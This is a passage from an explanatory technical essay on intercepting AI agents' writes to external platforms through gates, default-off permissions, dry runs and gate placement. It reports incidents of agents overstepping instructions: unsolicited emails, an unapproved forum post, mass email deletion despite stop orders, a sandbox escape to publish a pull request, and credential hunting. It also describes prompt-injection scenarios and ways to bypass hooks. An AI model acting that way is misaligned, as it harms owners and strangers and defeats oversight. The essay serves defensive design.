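# Dry runs, write gates and default-off permissions for AI agents that act on external platforms

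## What is an agent's write, and what does it mean to intercept one?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model requests an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues from there. Engineers call the program the harness, each request a tool call, and the available functions tools. Some tools only look up information. Others use the owner's passwords or keys to publish posts, send messages or spend money on platforms shared with other people. A wrong post or payment can mislead strangers or cost the owner money before anyone reviews it.

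Developers have three main safeguards against such actions. A gate checks each tool call before it takes effect and allows, refuses or holds it. With default-off write permission, the agent can publish or pay only after someone has switched that ability on. In a dry run, the agent works as usual, but the harness simulates or holds its posts and payments instead of carrying them out. All three require that a program or a person can step in after the model makes its request and before the platform acts on it.

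Suppose a small museum has put an agent in charge of its social media account and advertising budget. The agent has five tools. The first, read_mentions, fetches what other users have written about the museum. The second, save_draft, stores a text in the agent's workspace, a folder on the museum's own computer. The other three are publish_post, which puts a text on the museum's public page, delete_post, which removes one, and boost_post, which pays the platform to show a post to more people.

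### The path of one call

Suppose a curator asks the agent to announce that the museum will stay open late on Friday. The model writes the announcement, then produces a structured request with the name publish_post and the announcement as its argument. Nothing has happened outside the model yet, because a language model only generates output. The harness turns some of that output into actions.

Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A separate program, the MCP server, offers the tools, and a component of the harness, the MCP client, calls them. Apart from some metadata about the client and the protocol version, the client's request for the Friday post looks like this:

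```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "publish_post",
    "arguments": { "text": "We are open until 9 pm this Friday." }
  }
}
```

The first chance to stop the call comes before the client sends it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a system that holds back an agent's actions until it has checked them together, runs its checks at this point. The tool's name, arguments and destination are fixed by then, but no file has changed and no message has gone out. The harness can drop the call and give the model a refusal instead of a result.

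A person can also step in here. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tool-call section of the July 2026 specification, recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and that a human always be able to deny a call. The November 2024 version (Model Context Protocol, 2024) already recommended that a human have this ability. It remains only a recommendation, so a harness that forwards every call without asking anyone breaks none of the mandatory rules. The standard also leaves the form of user interaction to whoever builds the client.

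Next the request goes to the server, often over a network. Since the July 2026 version of the protocol, each call is one self-contained web request with the method and the tool's name in its headers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Server developers can also choose arguments to be copied into the headers. A program on the connection can therefore distinguish a publish_post from a read_mentions, and perhaps a boost of 20 euros from one of 2,000, without reading the body of the request.

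The server must validate the inputs and apply access controls, and it can refuse the call. It can also request further input, which leaves the call incomplete until the client retries with the answer. A server could use this to ask for confirmation.

If the server accepts the call, it sends its own request to the platform's API, the entry point the platform provides for programs, and it needs a credential to do so. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* treats the platform's token as separate from the token the client uses to identify itself to the server, and the authorization rules in Model Context Protocol (2026) forbid a server to pass the client's token along. In practice the owner often puts the platform's key into the server's configuration, so the museum's model never needs to see the key to the museum's account. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, the blogger peteski22 (2025)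 found this arrangement in the official servers for GitHub, Stripe and Grafana.

It matters who else can get that key, because a request that uses it to reach the platform by another route bypasses all the checks described so far. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a gate for the company's programming agent, includes a case in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens it could use.

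The platform is the last place where the call can fail. It may reject the request because the key does not cover publishing or the account has reached a spending cap. Otherwise it accepts the call as a valid request from the museum's account and publishes the post on the page. The response travels back through the server and the client to the model. A check on the response can raise an alarm, but by then the post is public. Gates at different points along this path differ in what they can inspect and how easily a call can bypass them.

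### Reads, writes and what staff can undo

A write is an action that changes something outside the agent's workspace, such as posting, sending a message, deleting something or making a payment. A read returns information without making any such change. save_draft is not a write, because the draft stays in the museum's own folder. If the tool stored drafts on the platform instead, the same call would be a write, though a harmless one that staff could undo by deleting the draft.

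The tool's own description is poor evidence for which of the two it is. MCP lets a server attach annotations about a tool's behaviour, but clients must treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted, so the museum has to draw up its own list.

Reads can also do harm. A web search that quotes a confidential email discloses the quoted text to whoever runs the search service, and the results put text written by strangers into the model's context. Anthropic's gate reflects these risks by applying its main check to web page fetches but not to local file reads.

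Among writes, the distinction that matters most is whether someone can restore the earlier state for everyone affected. Chen and colleagues separate changes to local files, which their system can roll back, from effects that reach a service or a person, which it can only delay beforehand or try to make up for afterwards. They say that a side effect *s* commits at time *t* when it becomes durable or externally visible, beyond the reach of automatic rollback. For publish_post this is the moment the request goes out to the platform. Something has gone wrong if

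$$\exists s, t : \text{commit}(s,t) \land \neg\,\text{Allowed}(s, C_t)$$

that is, if some effect commits at a time when the constraints then in force do not allow it. The constraints $C_t$ have three parts: what the user currently wants, what authority the agent currently has, and what the system's policy is. The subscript is there because all three can change. If the director withdraws the agent's permission to post at noon, a call that was in order at 11:59 is out of order at 12:01. To intercept a write is to settle the question of Allowed before the commit.

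Deleting a post does not reverse its commit. Suppose the agent mistakenly announces free admission on Friday, and staff remove the post five minutes later. The platform stops showing it, but the followers who read it still believe that Friday is free, some have forwarded it, and one has a screenshot. The deletion is a second write that limits the damage of the first. This is an old problem. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, discussed systems that keep some control over information after its release and found them rare and their mechanisms incomplete.

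On a typical platform the museum's tools compare as follows.

| Tool | Kind of call | What staff can restore afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| read_mentions | Read | Nothing has changed |
| save_draft | Change inside the workspace | Everything, by deleting the file |
| publish_post | Irreversible write | The look of the page, but not what people have read or copied |
| delete_post | Irreversible write | The text, as a new post without the old replies |
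| boost_post | Write, irreversible once the advertisement runs | The unspent part of the money |

### What each safeguard does to the same post

Suppose now that the agent has made a slip and the announcement names Thursday instead of Friday.

A gate checks the call against a rule. The check may be a few lines of code, a second language model's judgement, or a question to a member of staff. A gate can stop only the errors that its rule or approver can detect. If the museum's rule forbids texts over a certain length and links to unknown websites, the Thursday post passes and goes out.

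Under default-off write permission, the call fails regardless of the post's text, because nobody has authorized the agent to publish. Someone must first grant permission, for instance to use publish_post on the museum's own page at most twice a day until Sunday. The restriction can also apply before the agent attempts a call. MCP allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's authorization covers, so publish_post can be left out of the list the model receives. Once the grant is issued, however, it covers the Thursday post. Default-off permission limits the number and kind of mistakes an agent can make on the platform, but it doesn't check the content of the writes it allows.

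In a dry run, the harness sends the publish_post call to a preview or to a stub, which answers the call without performing it. The stub has to return something because the model's next step depends on the result. The harness records the text that would have been published, and a curator who reads the record has a fair chance of noticing the wrong day. The announcement still hasn't been published, so somebody must start the real run, in which the agent may behave differently.

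Default-off permission is a rule, and a gate is the usual way to enforce it. A dry run can show which permissions an agent needs before anyone grants them.

### Why an agent makes a harmful call

Anthropic's account of its gate lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. All four can occur at the museum.

The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve. For example, a curator asks it to get more people to an opening, and it spends 300 euros on boost_post, an expense nobody had mentioned. Anthropic's internal log contains several such incidents, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. Such overreach is hard to catch because it looks like sensible problem-solving.

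An agent makes an honest mistake when it has a wrong belief about how far its action reaches. For example, it might mistake the museum's live page for a test account and fill it with trial posts.

Another problem is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads. For example, a stranger writes a comment that mentions the museum and tells the agent to publish an advertisement. The agent fetches the comment with read_mentions and follows the instruction as if it had come from the staff.

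The last item on Anthropic's list is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Such an agent might care about the follower count for its own sake, and spend the budget on reach while telling the staff that the money is untouched. Anthropic did not see this in practice when it published the list, but that observation covers only its models at that time.

Anthropic argues that the defence is the same in every case: block the action. This is largely right, because a check on the call itself works regardless of why the model made it. It can stop a 300-euro payment whether enthusiasm or a stranger's comment led to it. But Anthropic also tuned its gate to overeagerness and honest mistakes, the cases for which it had examples, and how hard the agent will push against a refusal depends on the cause. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that mechanisms that reduce accidents are often essential,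 but that those a user can deliberately bypass have little value as protection. A confirmation step that the agent could switch off by editing a settings file would stop most honest mistakes at the museum, but it would be a weak defence against an agent acting on a stranger's instructions or on a goal of its own.

### Older forms of the same ideas

Interception of this kind is much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes work for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The danger was a legitimate user who wrote hostile programs. The study recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough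 to analyse and test completely.

Anderson gave the example of a Honeywell machine that did not always run its check. It confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but mostly suspended this restriction while the operating system was working on the user's behalf. Counting the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to test completely. The same requirements apply to the museum, so its agent must have no way to edit the gate's rules and no second route to the account, such as a browser that is already logged in. Complete testing is harder when a gate relies on a language model's judgement, as Anthropic's does in less obvious cases, because no set of tests covers every answer the model might give.

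Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles apply directly to agents. The first, fail-safe defaults, means that a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. They argue that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, so someone soon complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which nobody may notice in normal use. Default-off write permission applies this principle to tools. The second, complete mediation, means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were therefore wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A gate that allows today's post because a curator approved yesterday's has this weakness.

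Dry runs come from everyday software tools. Terraform, which sets up servers and networks from a written description, has a plan command that lists the changes it would make. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, offers a server-side dry run, in which the real server processes a request almost as usual but does not store the result. The build tool make has an option, -n, which according to GNU's manual prints the commands make would run without executing them, "except in certain circumstances". One exception, described in manpagez's copy of the manual section *Instead of Executing Recipes*, concerns included makefiles, which are further files of build instructions that the main one loads. Make still runs the commands that update those files, so running make -n can change them.

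## Why is it not enough to tell an agent not to post or spend?

Instead of using these controls, the museum could add one line to the agent's instructions telling it to ask a member of staff before it posts or pays for anything. This is easy to do and usually works, because the harness places the line in the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it produces its next output. But no part of the program enforces the line, so if the model requests publish_post anyway, the harness carries out the call like any other. Four incidents that became public between December 2025 and July 2026 show how relying on such an instruction goes wrong in practice.

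### When no instruction covers the case

AI Village is a public experiment by the non-profit Sage. Its agents run on models from several companies and pursue open-ended goals, each with its own computer and internet access. On 22 December 2025, the organisers asked ten agents to spend the week doing as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people. An act would count only if the person confirmed that they appreciated it. The organisers' message, reproduced on the project's own page, *Do random acts of kindness!* (AI Digest, 2025), placed no limit on contacting strangers.

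The agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. On Christmas Day an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, one of the designers of the Go programming language, and he responded with a furious public post. The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed the event from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025). The agent found Pike's address in the public record of a code change. Over about six minutes it filled in the address, subject and text on the ordinary Gmail page and clicked Send. It then checked that the Sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. All the checks it logged were about whether the email had gone out, not whether Pike would want it.

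The organisers had already reported a warning sign in AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published that November. Within two weeks, some of the agents had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and most of them contained errors or inventions. After the Pike email, Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, conceded that they should probably have changed the agents' instructions at the time of the earlier emails.

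On 26 December, Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first, and they stopped. They had begun preparing contributions to open-source software projects instead, so 37 minutes later he also ruled out comments and pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, and they stopped that too. When they later built a website where people could ask for help, they requested Binksmith's approval and waited for it. This part of the story comes from a summary that a language model wrote for AI Digest, so details may be wrong, but it suggests that the agents followed a clear rule once they had one. However, Binksmith had to think of each channel separately.

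Each agent had a Google Workspace account from which it could email anyone. Default-off permission for mail to new recipients would have stopped the email to Pike. Some email providers already offer this. According to Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026), the owner of an agent's account can limit outgoing mail to a list of approved recipients, and Nylas rejects any other message before it is sent. A gate that checked only the wording would probably have let the email through, since it was polite and harmless. In a dry run, the organisers would have seen a list of well-known programmers about to receive unsolicited mail.

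Binksmith explained that the project kept the accounts open because it wanted to observe agents doing real tasks, such as running a shop, that require them to reach people. Willison first thought an instruction was a poor substitute for disabling the accounts, but then noticed that an agent free to visit any website could register a new email address elsewhere. A block on one account therefore needs to be combined with either a restriction on the agent's network access or an instruction.

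In March 2026 an agent at Meta also wrote to people without being asked. An engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information, a technology news outlet that saw internal messages and an incident report, reported that the agent then posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. Only the engineer was supposed to see the reply, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

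The advice was wrong, and an employee who followed it took actions that led to other staff having access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that no user data had been mishandled, that the agent had only answered a question, and that further checks by the employee would have prevented the incident. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

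Clayton's defence is reasonable for the exposed data, but a forum post is a write, and this one did harm through somebody who read it. The agent was able to post, although the engineer had asked only for an analysis. If posting had been off by default, or if a gate had held the reply for approval, the answer would have gone only to the engineer. The engineer might not have noticed the mistake, though. The Verge points out that the engineer might have planned to post the answer anyway, in which case approval would have changed little.

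### How an instruction gets lost or loses out

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a computer in her home. She asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting her mail in bulk anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot in which she messages the agent from her phone three times within about two minutes, telling it to stop, while it keeps issuing commands. She then ran to the computer and ended the agent's processes by hand. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, while NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* refers to the entire inbox.

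According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction through compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches the limit, the harness replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. Yue had tried the same request for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the shortened version left out her instruction to wait.

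This is Yue's own reading of events, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records it as such. It explains the missing rule better than the deletions, since losing an instruction to wait for permission doesn't by itself explain why an agent would go from suggesting to deleting. Yue had removed every line she could find in the agent's configuration files that encouraged it to be proactive, but she wrote that she might have missed one and had not worked that part out.

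Whatever the cause, the agent could run commands on Yue's computer, including a mail program with access to her account, and her order to wait existed only as text in the conversation. A credential that allowed reading but not deleting would have prevented the loss. So would a gate that held each deletion until she approved it, because compaction shortens the conversation but doesn't change the gate's rules. The test inbox was a sensible precaution but too small to reproduce the conditions under which the agent failed. A dry run on the real inbox, with a stub in place of the delete command, would probably have triggered the same compaction and shown her the attempted deletions without removing any mail.

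Her messages from the phone failed for a related reason. They only gave the model more text to read, when she needed a switch that acted on the harness or the account. After the incident, the agent apologised and saved to its memory what it called a hard rule to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. The rule may last longer than a line in a chat, but it still works only if the model reads and follows it.

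An agent can also have all its instructions and follow the wrong one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had it work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions ask participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model found a real improvement and followed the contest's instructions, submitting it as a pull request.

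In this case there was also a technical barrier. The model ran in a sandbox, which was supposed to block outside access. It spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and opened a public pull request. The sandbox had been enough for earlier models, which gave up on that step when they met the restriction, but OpenAI had not yet dealt with a model that kept trying. If the model had also had no access to a credential that could open a public pull request, getting past the sandbox would not have been enough to publish the result.

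OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already read it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. The leaked text described a useful training method, and the contest arguably benefited. If the text had contained a customer's data, closing the pull request would not have made that data private again.

OpenAI suspended access to the model. It had found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, so it trained this one to retain them better. It also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity. These are OpenAI's own assessments, and it gives no rates.

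### A rules file and a gate in the same experiment

Incidents are a poor guide to how often agents disregard instructions, because nobody reports the sessions in which nothing happened. Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher, tried to measure how often they do in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. He published his hypotheses and analysis code before the experiment so that he could not fit them to the results afterwards. He wanted to compare a gate with a rules file, a page of standing instructions that programming agents read when they start work on a project.

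Four agents took part: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Dhuri's prepaid credit for Gemini CLI ran out, but the other three also faced four kinds of temptation. In the first, a service refused the agent's request, and the documentation mentioned an old route marked as not to be used. In the second, the agent's access token did not work, but a nearby file contained a more powerful one, and the documentation described a destructive administrator command. The third used prompt injection, with a planted instruction to send the agent's token to a certain address. In the fourth, a file recommended a software package that Dhuri had made up.

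The service was a mock on which no request could do real damage. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts, so the results don't show how well those prompts work. His gate, a filter between the agent and the service, used no language model. It refused and logged any request on a fixed list.

Each agent worked on five small projects for each temptation and condition, for a total of 15 runs per combination. The conditions were no file, the rules file with an added rule about that temptation, and a neutral text of similar length. The package set had no gate. The counts for the other three follow.

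| Temptation | No file, with gate: runs with a blocked attempt | Rules file, with gate: runs with a blocked attempt | Neutral file, no gate: runs in which the request arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route marked as not to be used | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Destructive command | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Planted instruction | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs. They sent 11 forbidden requests, and the gate blocked all of them. That result is less impressive because Dhuri built the temptations himself and could put exactly the right requests on the list. Without the gate, a forbidden request reached the mock service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service refused it in 3 of those.

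The two totals do not measure the gate's effect, because the ungated runs used a different file. Agents also learn about the gate when it refuses a request, since the refusal names it, and they may then give up or keep trying. In one run, OpenCode sent seven forbidden requests, then cited in its final report the rule that such a command needs a second person's confirmation. The gate also removed one of the planted instructions before the agents could read it.

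For his most important comparison, Dhuri planned to run the agents both with and without the gate in the no-file and rules-file conditions, but an error in his script put the gate in front of all those runs at the three boundaries in the table. He therefore cannot say whether the rules file changes what an agent does without the gate. We can learn very little from three attempts without the file and two with it. Dhuri had also set a minimum of 20 runs per condition for any verdict, but he had only 15, so he reached no verdict on any of his hypotheses about the boundaries.

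In the study, all five blocked attempts came from OpenCode with DeepSeek, as did six of the seven requests that arrived when there was no gate. Claude Code and Codex CLI made no forbidden requests in 60 gated runs. The study cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, but an owner who tests a rule with one agent evidently learns little about whether another will follow it.

The file may also have done some good. Without it, in all five runs on the destructive command, OpenCode used the powerful token it had found. With a rule against using such credentials, OpenCode tried to use the token once, and the gate stopped it before the token reached the service. Five runs per condition are too few to establish whether the file helped.

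Agents can also interpret the same rule differently. On ordinary programming tasks, Codex CLI's score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0 percent without the rules file to 67.7 percent with it, while the other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. The rules required a safeguard against carrying out the same request twice, and also required agents to implement exactly what each task asked. Codex CLI added the safeguard where the task had not mentioned it, and the hidden tests failed. Dhuri concedes that the line was badly written and that the agent's interpretation was defensible. The museum's staff would write their instructions no more carefully, and would learn how the agent interprets them only when it acts.

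### What rare lapses cost

On this evidence, agents mostly comply. They made no attempt in 85 of Dhuri's 90 gated runs, even though he designed each run to tempt them, and the AI Village agents stopped sending email when Binksmith told them to. An instruction is probably enough for work that staff can correct, such as drafts in the museum's own folder.

For posts and payments the number of opportunities matters too. If an agent breaks a rule with probability $p$ in each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one breach in $n$ tasks is

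$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the museum's agent disregards the rule about posting in one task out of 1,000 and does ten tasks a day, the chance of at least one unapproved post in a year is about 97 percent. The one in 1,000 is made up, and nobody has measured the real figure for agents on social media. The calculation also assumes that lapses are independent, which is unlikely. Yue's agent behaved for weeks and then deleted mail faster than she could stop it, so a long period without a lapse is weak evidence that an agent will keep following an instruction.

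A gate changes this calculation because the agent's lapse no longer leads directly to a post, but the instruction is still needed. Dhuri's gate worked because he could list in advance every request it should refuse. The museum can do the same for a rule such as "no posts without a grant", but not for "do not bother people who would rather be left alone". For that rule, it still depends on its instructions to the agent and on staff who review messages before they go out.

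## Where can a gate stand between an agent and a platform?

Dhuri put his gate directly between the agents and one mock service. The museum can put its gate for publish_post in any of five places: the harness, a proxy in front of the tool server, the tool server itself, the platform's credential check, or the exit from the museum's network. The position determines what information the gate can use to check a post, who can switch the gate off, and which posts never reach it.

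### A hook inside the harness

A hook is code that the harness runs at a fixed moment, in this case just before a tool call. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which describes a policy check for agents, lists such hook points in Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain and CrewAI. In each case, the harness waits for the check's decision before it runs the tool. Even if a stranger's comment leads the model to request a post, the harness still runs the hook.

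In Claude Code, a hook receives the tool's name, its arguments and the current folder. It can be a short script, a prompt to a language model or, as an experimental feature, a second agent that reads files before it decides. Such an agent could check the text passed to publish_post against the curator's notes and notice that the museum stays open late on Friday, not Thursday.

A user can usually switch a hook off. One line in a Claude Code settings file disables all of a user's own hooks, but not any managed hooks an administrator has installed. *Governed MCP* (2026) adds that the operating system does not prevent an agent that controls the harness's process from skipping the check.

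A hook can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a hook script is missing, crashes or runs out of time, Claude Code normally continues as if the hook had not blocked the call. By default, then, a museum that mistyped the path to its script would have no gate. Exit code 2 blocks the call, but exit code 1, which most programs use to report a failure, does not. A setting available since version 2.1.295 makes a failed hook block the call.

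*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a research system from March 2026 that modifies the software libraries through which a harness communicates with a language model, so it does not depend on each harness's own hooks. When a response contains a tool call, Aegis pauses the agent and sends the call to a separate service. The service extracts all the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks or leaks of personal data, and applies the owner's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for up to five minutes while a person decides. Aegis works with 14 frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build harnesses.

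In the tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 percent. All six were database queries that contained an "or" condition. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to respond. The detection result is weaker than it looks, because Yuan and colleagues assembled the 48 attacks from published techniques, which favors a gate that searches for known patterns. Even if the attacks were a random sample, zero misses in 48 would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6 percent. None of the patterns checks for a wrong opening day, and the museum would have to write its own rule to stop a 300-euro boost_post. Aegis also does not cover calls made outside the modified libraries.

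Approval steps built into a framework can also fail when an agent requests several actions in the same step. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, other actions requested in the same step could go ahead during the pause. If the museum's agent requested a boost and a post together, the post could appear while the curator was still considering the boost. When Khan ran live models on unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a standard set of retail tasks, the models made their writes one after another, so the fault had no effect.

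Khan's fix is SoundGate, a gate outside the framework that holds every write until someone has approved or rejected it. It blocked all the violations he had measured and added about a millisecond per write. This result holds only if every write goes through SoundGate.

### A proxy in front of the tool servers

A proxy is a separate program between the client and the tool server that forwards only the requests it allows. With a proxy, the museum could apply one set of rules to several harnesses. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, in public preview in April 2026, checks each call's tool and arguments against written rules. It does not yet detect harmful sequences of individually acceptable calls. For example, ten polite replies to ten strangers could pass even if the museum would object to the campaign as a whole.

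Some MCP servers run on the same computer as the client and exchange messages with it without using the network. A proxy can cover these servers too if it runs on that computer. The proxy in *SchemaCaps* (2026) added 0.47 milliseconds per call on a small test machine.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, argue that a proxy is useful even when the platform checks permissions itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise the open issues in one project, but its credential allows it to read many. The platform would accept a request for any of them. A proxy with a rule for this agent can refuse requests for the other projects. It can also remove confidential fields from the response before the model receives them, and it keeps the platform's credential out of the agent's reach.

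The evaluation of the proxy covered 3,621 trials with four models and mock versions of two work-tracking systems, Jira and ServiceNow. A trial failed if protected data reached the model or its answer, or if a forbidden change took effect. In the main comparison, the failure rate was 57.6 percent for agents with only written instructions and 0.2 percent for agents with the proxy. The proxy also reduced the share of requests that agents fulfilled from 79.1 to 60.9 percent. However, the share of trials in which an agent did useful work without a leak or forbidden change rose by 21.8 percentage points. The evaluation did not cover production write controls or lasting approvals, so it is better evidence that the proxy can protect data than that it can control posts.

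Anyone who can edit the client's configuration may be able to bypass the proxy by connecting the client directly to the tool server. *Mandato* (2026) prevents this by having the servers accept connections only from the proxy, which identifies itself with a certificate.

### The tool server and Cloudflare's WriteGuard

By the time a call reaches the tool's code on the server, the server has identified the caller and checked that the arguments have the right form. Cloudflare, a network and security company, describes this as the last point where anyone can refuse the call before the tool runs. A check here still applies if the user switches to another harness. Only the server's operator can turn it off, so if an outside company runs the server, the museum depends on the settings that company offers.

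Cloudflare built a gate of this kind, WriteGuard, for its own staff. In *WriteGuard*, Roe-Meschke and Johnson use an imagined engineer, Joe, to explain why it is needed. One of Joe's agents closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon while Joe closes others by hand. The ticketing system records every change under his name, so nobody can easily tell which tickets to reopen.

Cloudflare's MCP servers originally offered only tools that read. Employees in engineering, sales and other departments then asked for tools that could make changes. The company decided against relying on controls in the client, such as written skills or confirmation prompts, because they behave differently in each harness and users can disable them. In *Scaling MCP adoption* (2026), Cloudflare had already given a related reason for avoiding servers on employees' own computers: administrators could not control which software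 ran there or whether it was up to date.

WriteGuard gives each tool one of four risk tiers.

| Tier | Cloudflare's examples |
|---|---|
| Read Only | Search issues, view a proposed code change |
| Minimal Impact | Add a reaction, mark a notification as read |
| Contained Write | Add a comment, update a field in an issue |
| Critical | Merge code, start a production deployment, delete records in bulk |

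Each tool also has a switch that enables or disables it, and a setting for where to put a label that identifies the agent. Roe-Meschke and Johnson show how this works with three tools for GitLab, a platform where programmers store and review code. The tool get_merge_request fetches a proposed change, and WriteGuard lets the call through unaltered. When an agent uses create_mr_note to comment on the change, WriteGuard adds the label to the comment and then runs the tool. The third tool, merge_mr, accepts the change into the main code, which at Cloudflare usually triggers a deployment. Cloudflare wants a person to take that step, so it has disabled the tool for agents. If an agent calls merge_mr, WriteGuard blocks the call before the tool's code runs and records the attempt.

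WriteGuard's audit log records the server, tool, tier, user, client, duration and outcome of a call, and omits values it classes as secret. WriteGuard sends these events separately from the response, so the agent does not have to wait. Cloudflare has not yet decided what delivery guarantees customers need, which matters to anyone who wants to use the log as proof of what an agent did.

The tiers don't separate reversible writes from irreversible ones. Roe-Meschke and Johnson's sample configuration classifies the tool for sending email as a Contained Write and enables it. With those settings, Rob Pike would still have received the AI Village agent's email, with a label telling him more about the sender. The museum should put publish_post in the Critical tier and keep it disabled until someone grants permission.

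InfoQ's *Cloudflare WriteGuard Brings Fine-Grained Security Controls for MCP Servers* (2026) reported in August that WriteGuard had entered private beta. Customers get it in Cloudflare's portal, a shared entry point in front of their MCP servers. Cloudflare advertises that customers don't need to change those servers and that write tools stay off until someone allows them. WriteGuard works as a proxy here, so customers also have to stop clients from connecting to the servers directly. It turns tools on or off rather than judging individual calls, but an administrator can still put a tool in the wrong tier. Cloudflare has published no error rates for WriteGuard, and nobody outside the company knows how often that happens.

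### Which person is behind the write?

At Cloudflare, an agent works with its user's permissions, so it may not close a ticket that the user may not close. Cloudflare considered giving agents separate accounts but rejected the idea, because administrators would have had to manage a second set of permissions and it would have been less clear who was responsible for an agent's actions. The drawback of sharing permissions is that the ticketing system receives only the user's credentials, so WriteGuard labels each supported write as the work of an agent session acting for that user.

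*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends solving the problem in the credential. An agent that operates a website in the user's browser, for instance, impersonates the user, and the website can't tell the two apart. Under delegation, the access token identifies both the user who gave the authority and the agent using it. A platform that supported such tokens could show in the museum's records that an agent had published a post on a certain curator's behalf.

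Tracing an action to the person who authorised it becomes harder when agents pass work to each other. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that OAuth, the common standard for granting programs access to an account, handles a single step from a person to an agent well, but that after two or three further steps no production system can establish who authorised the final action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records one agent's call to an outside service but not which agent assigned the task. If the museum had one agent plan its campaigns and another publish the posts, it would have to attach the curator's name to the task from the start, and the agents would have to pass it on. Platforms also lack this information, according to Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), because agents' requests reach them through intermediaries that hide the user.

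### The platform's own permissions

If the museum's key covers reading but not publishing, the platform will reject publish_post even if every earlier gate has allowed it. The check applies to any program that uses the key, and only someone with administrative access to the account can extend the key's permissions. But once the key covers publishing, the platform has little basis for rejecting a particular post, because it doesn't have the curator's request to compare the post with.

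Google Cloud offers a finer control for its own MCP servers. According to Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management*, a caller needs one permission to use MCP tools in a project and another for the underlying resource, such as a dataset. An administrator can restrict the first permission by tool, service or the client program making the call. Google enforces the restriction on its side, whatever harness the agent uses.

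Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* contains a ready-made deny policy that blocks every tool not marked as read-only. It treats unmarked tools as able to write, so a forgotten mark leads to a blocked call rather than an unintended change. The marks are more trustworthy here than on an unknown server because Google supplies both the tools and the policy system. Administrators can apply the policy to a project, a folder of projects or a whole organisation.

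The policy does not apply to MCP servers outside Google Cloud, and it restricts only the permission to call MCP tools. An agent with write access to a dataset could therefore still change the dataset through Google's ordinary API without breaking the policy. To prevent that, the administrator must also remove the agent's write permission on the dataset, which blocks its writes by every route.

### The network exit

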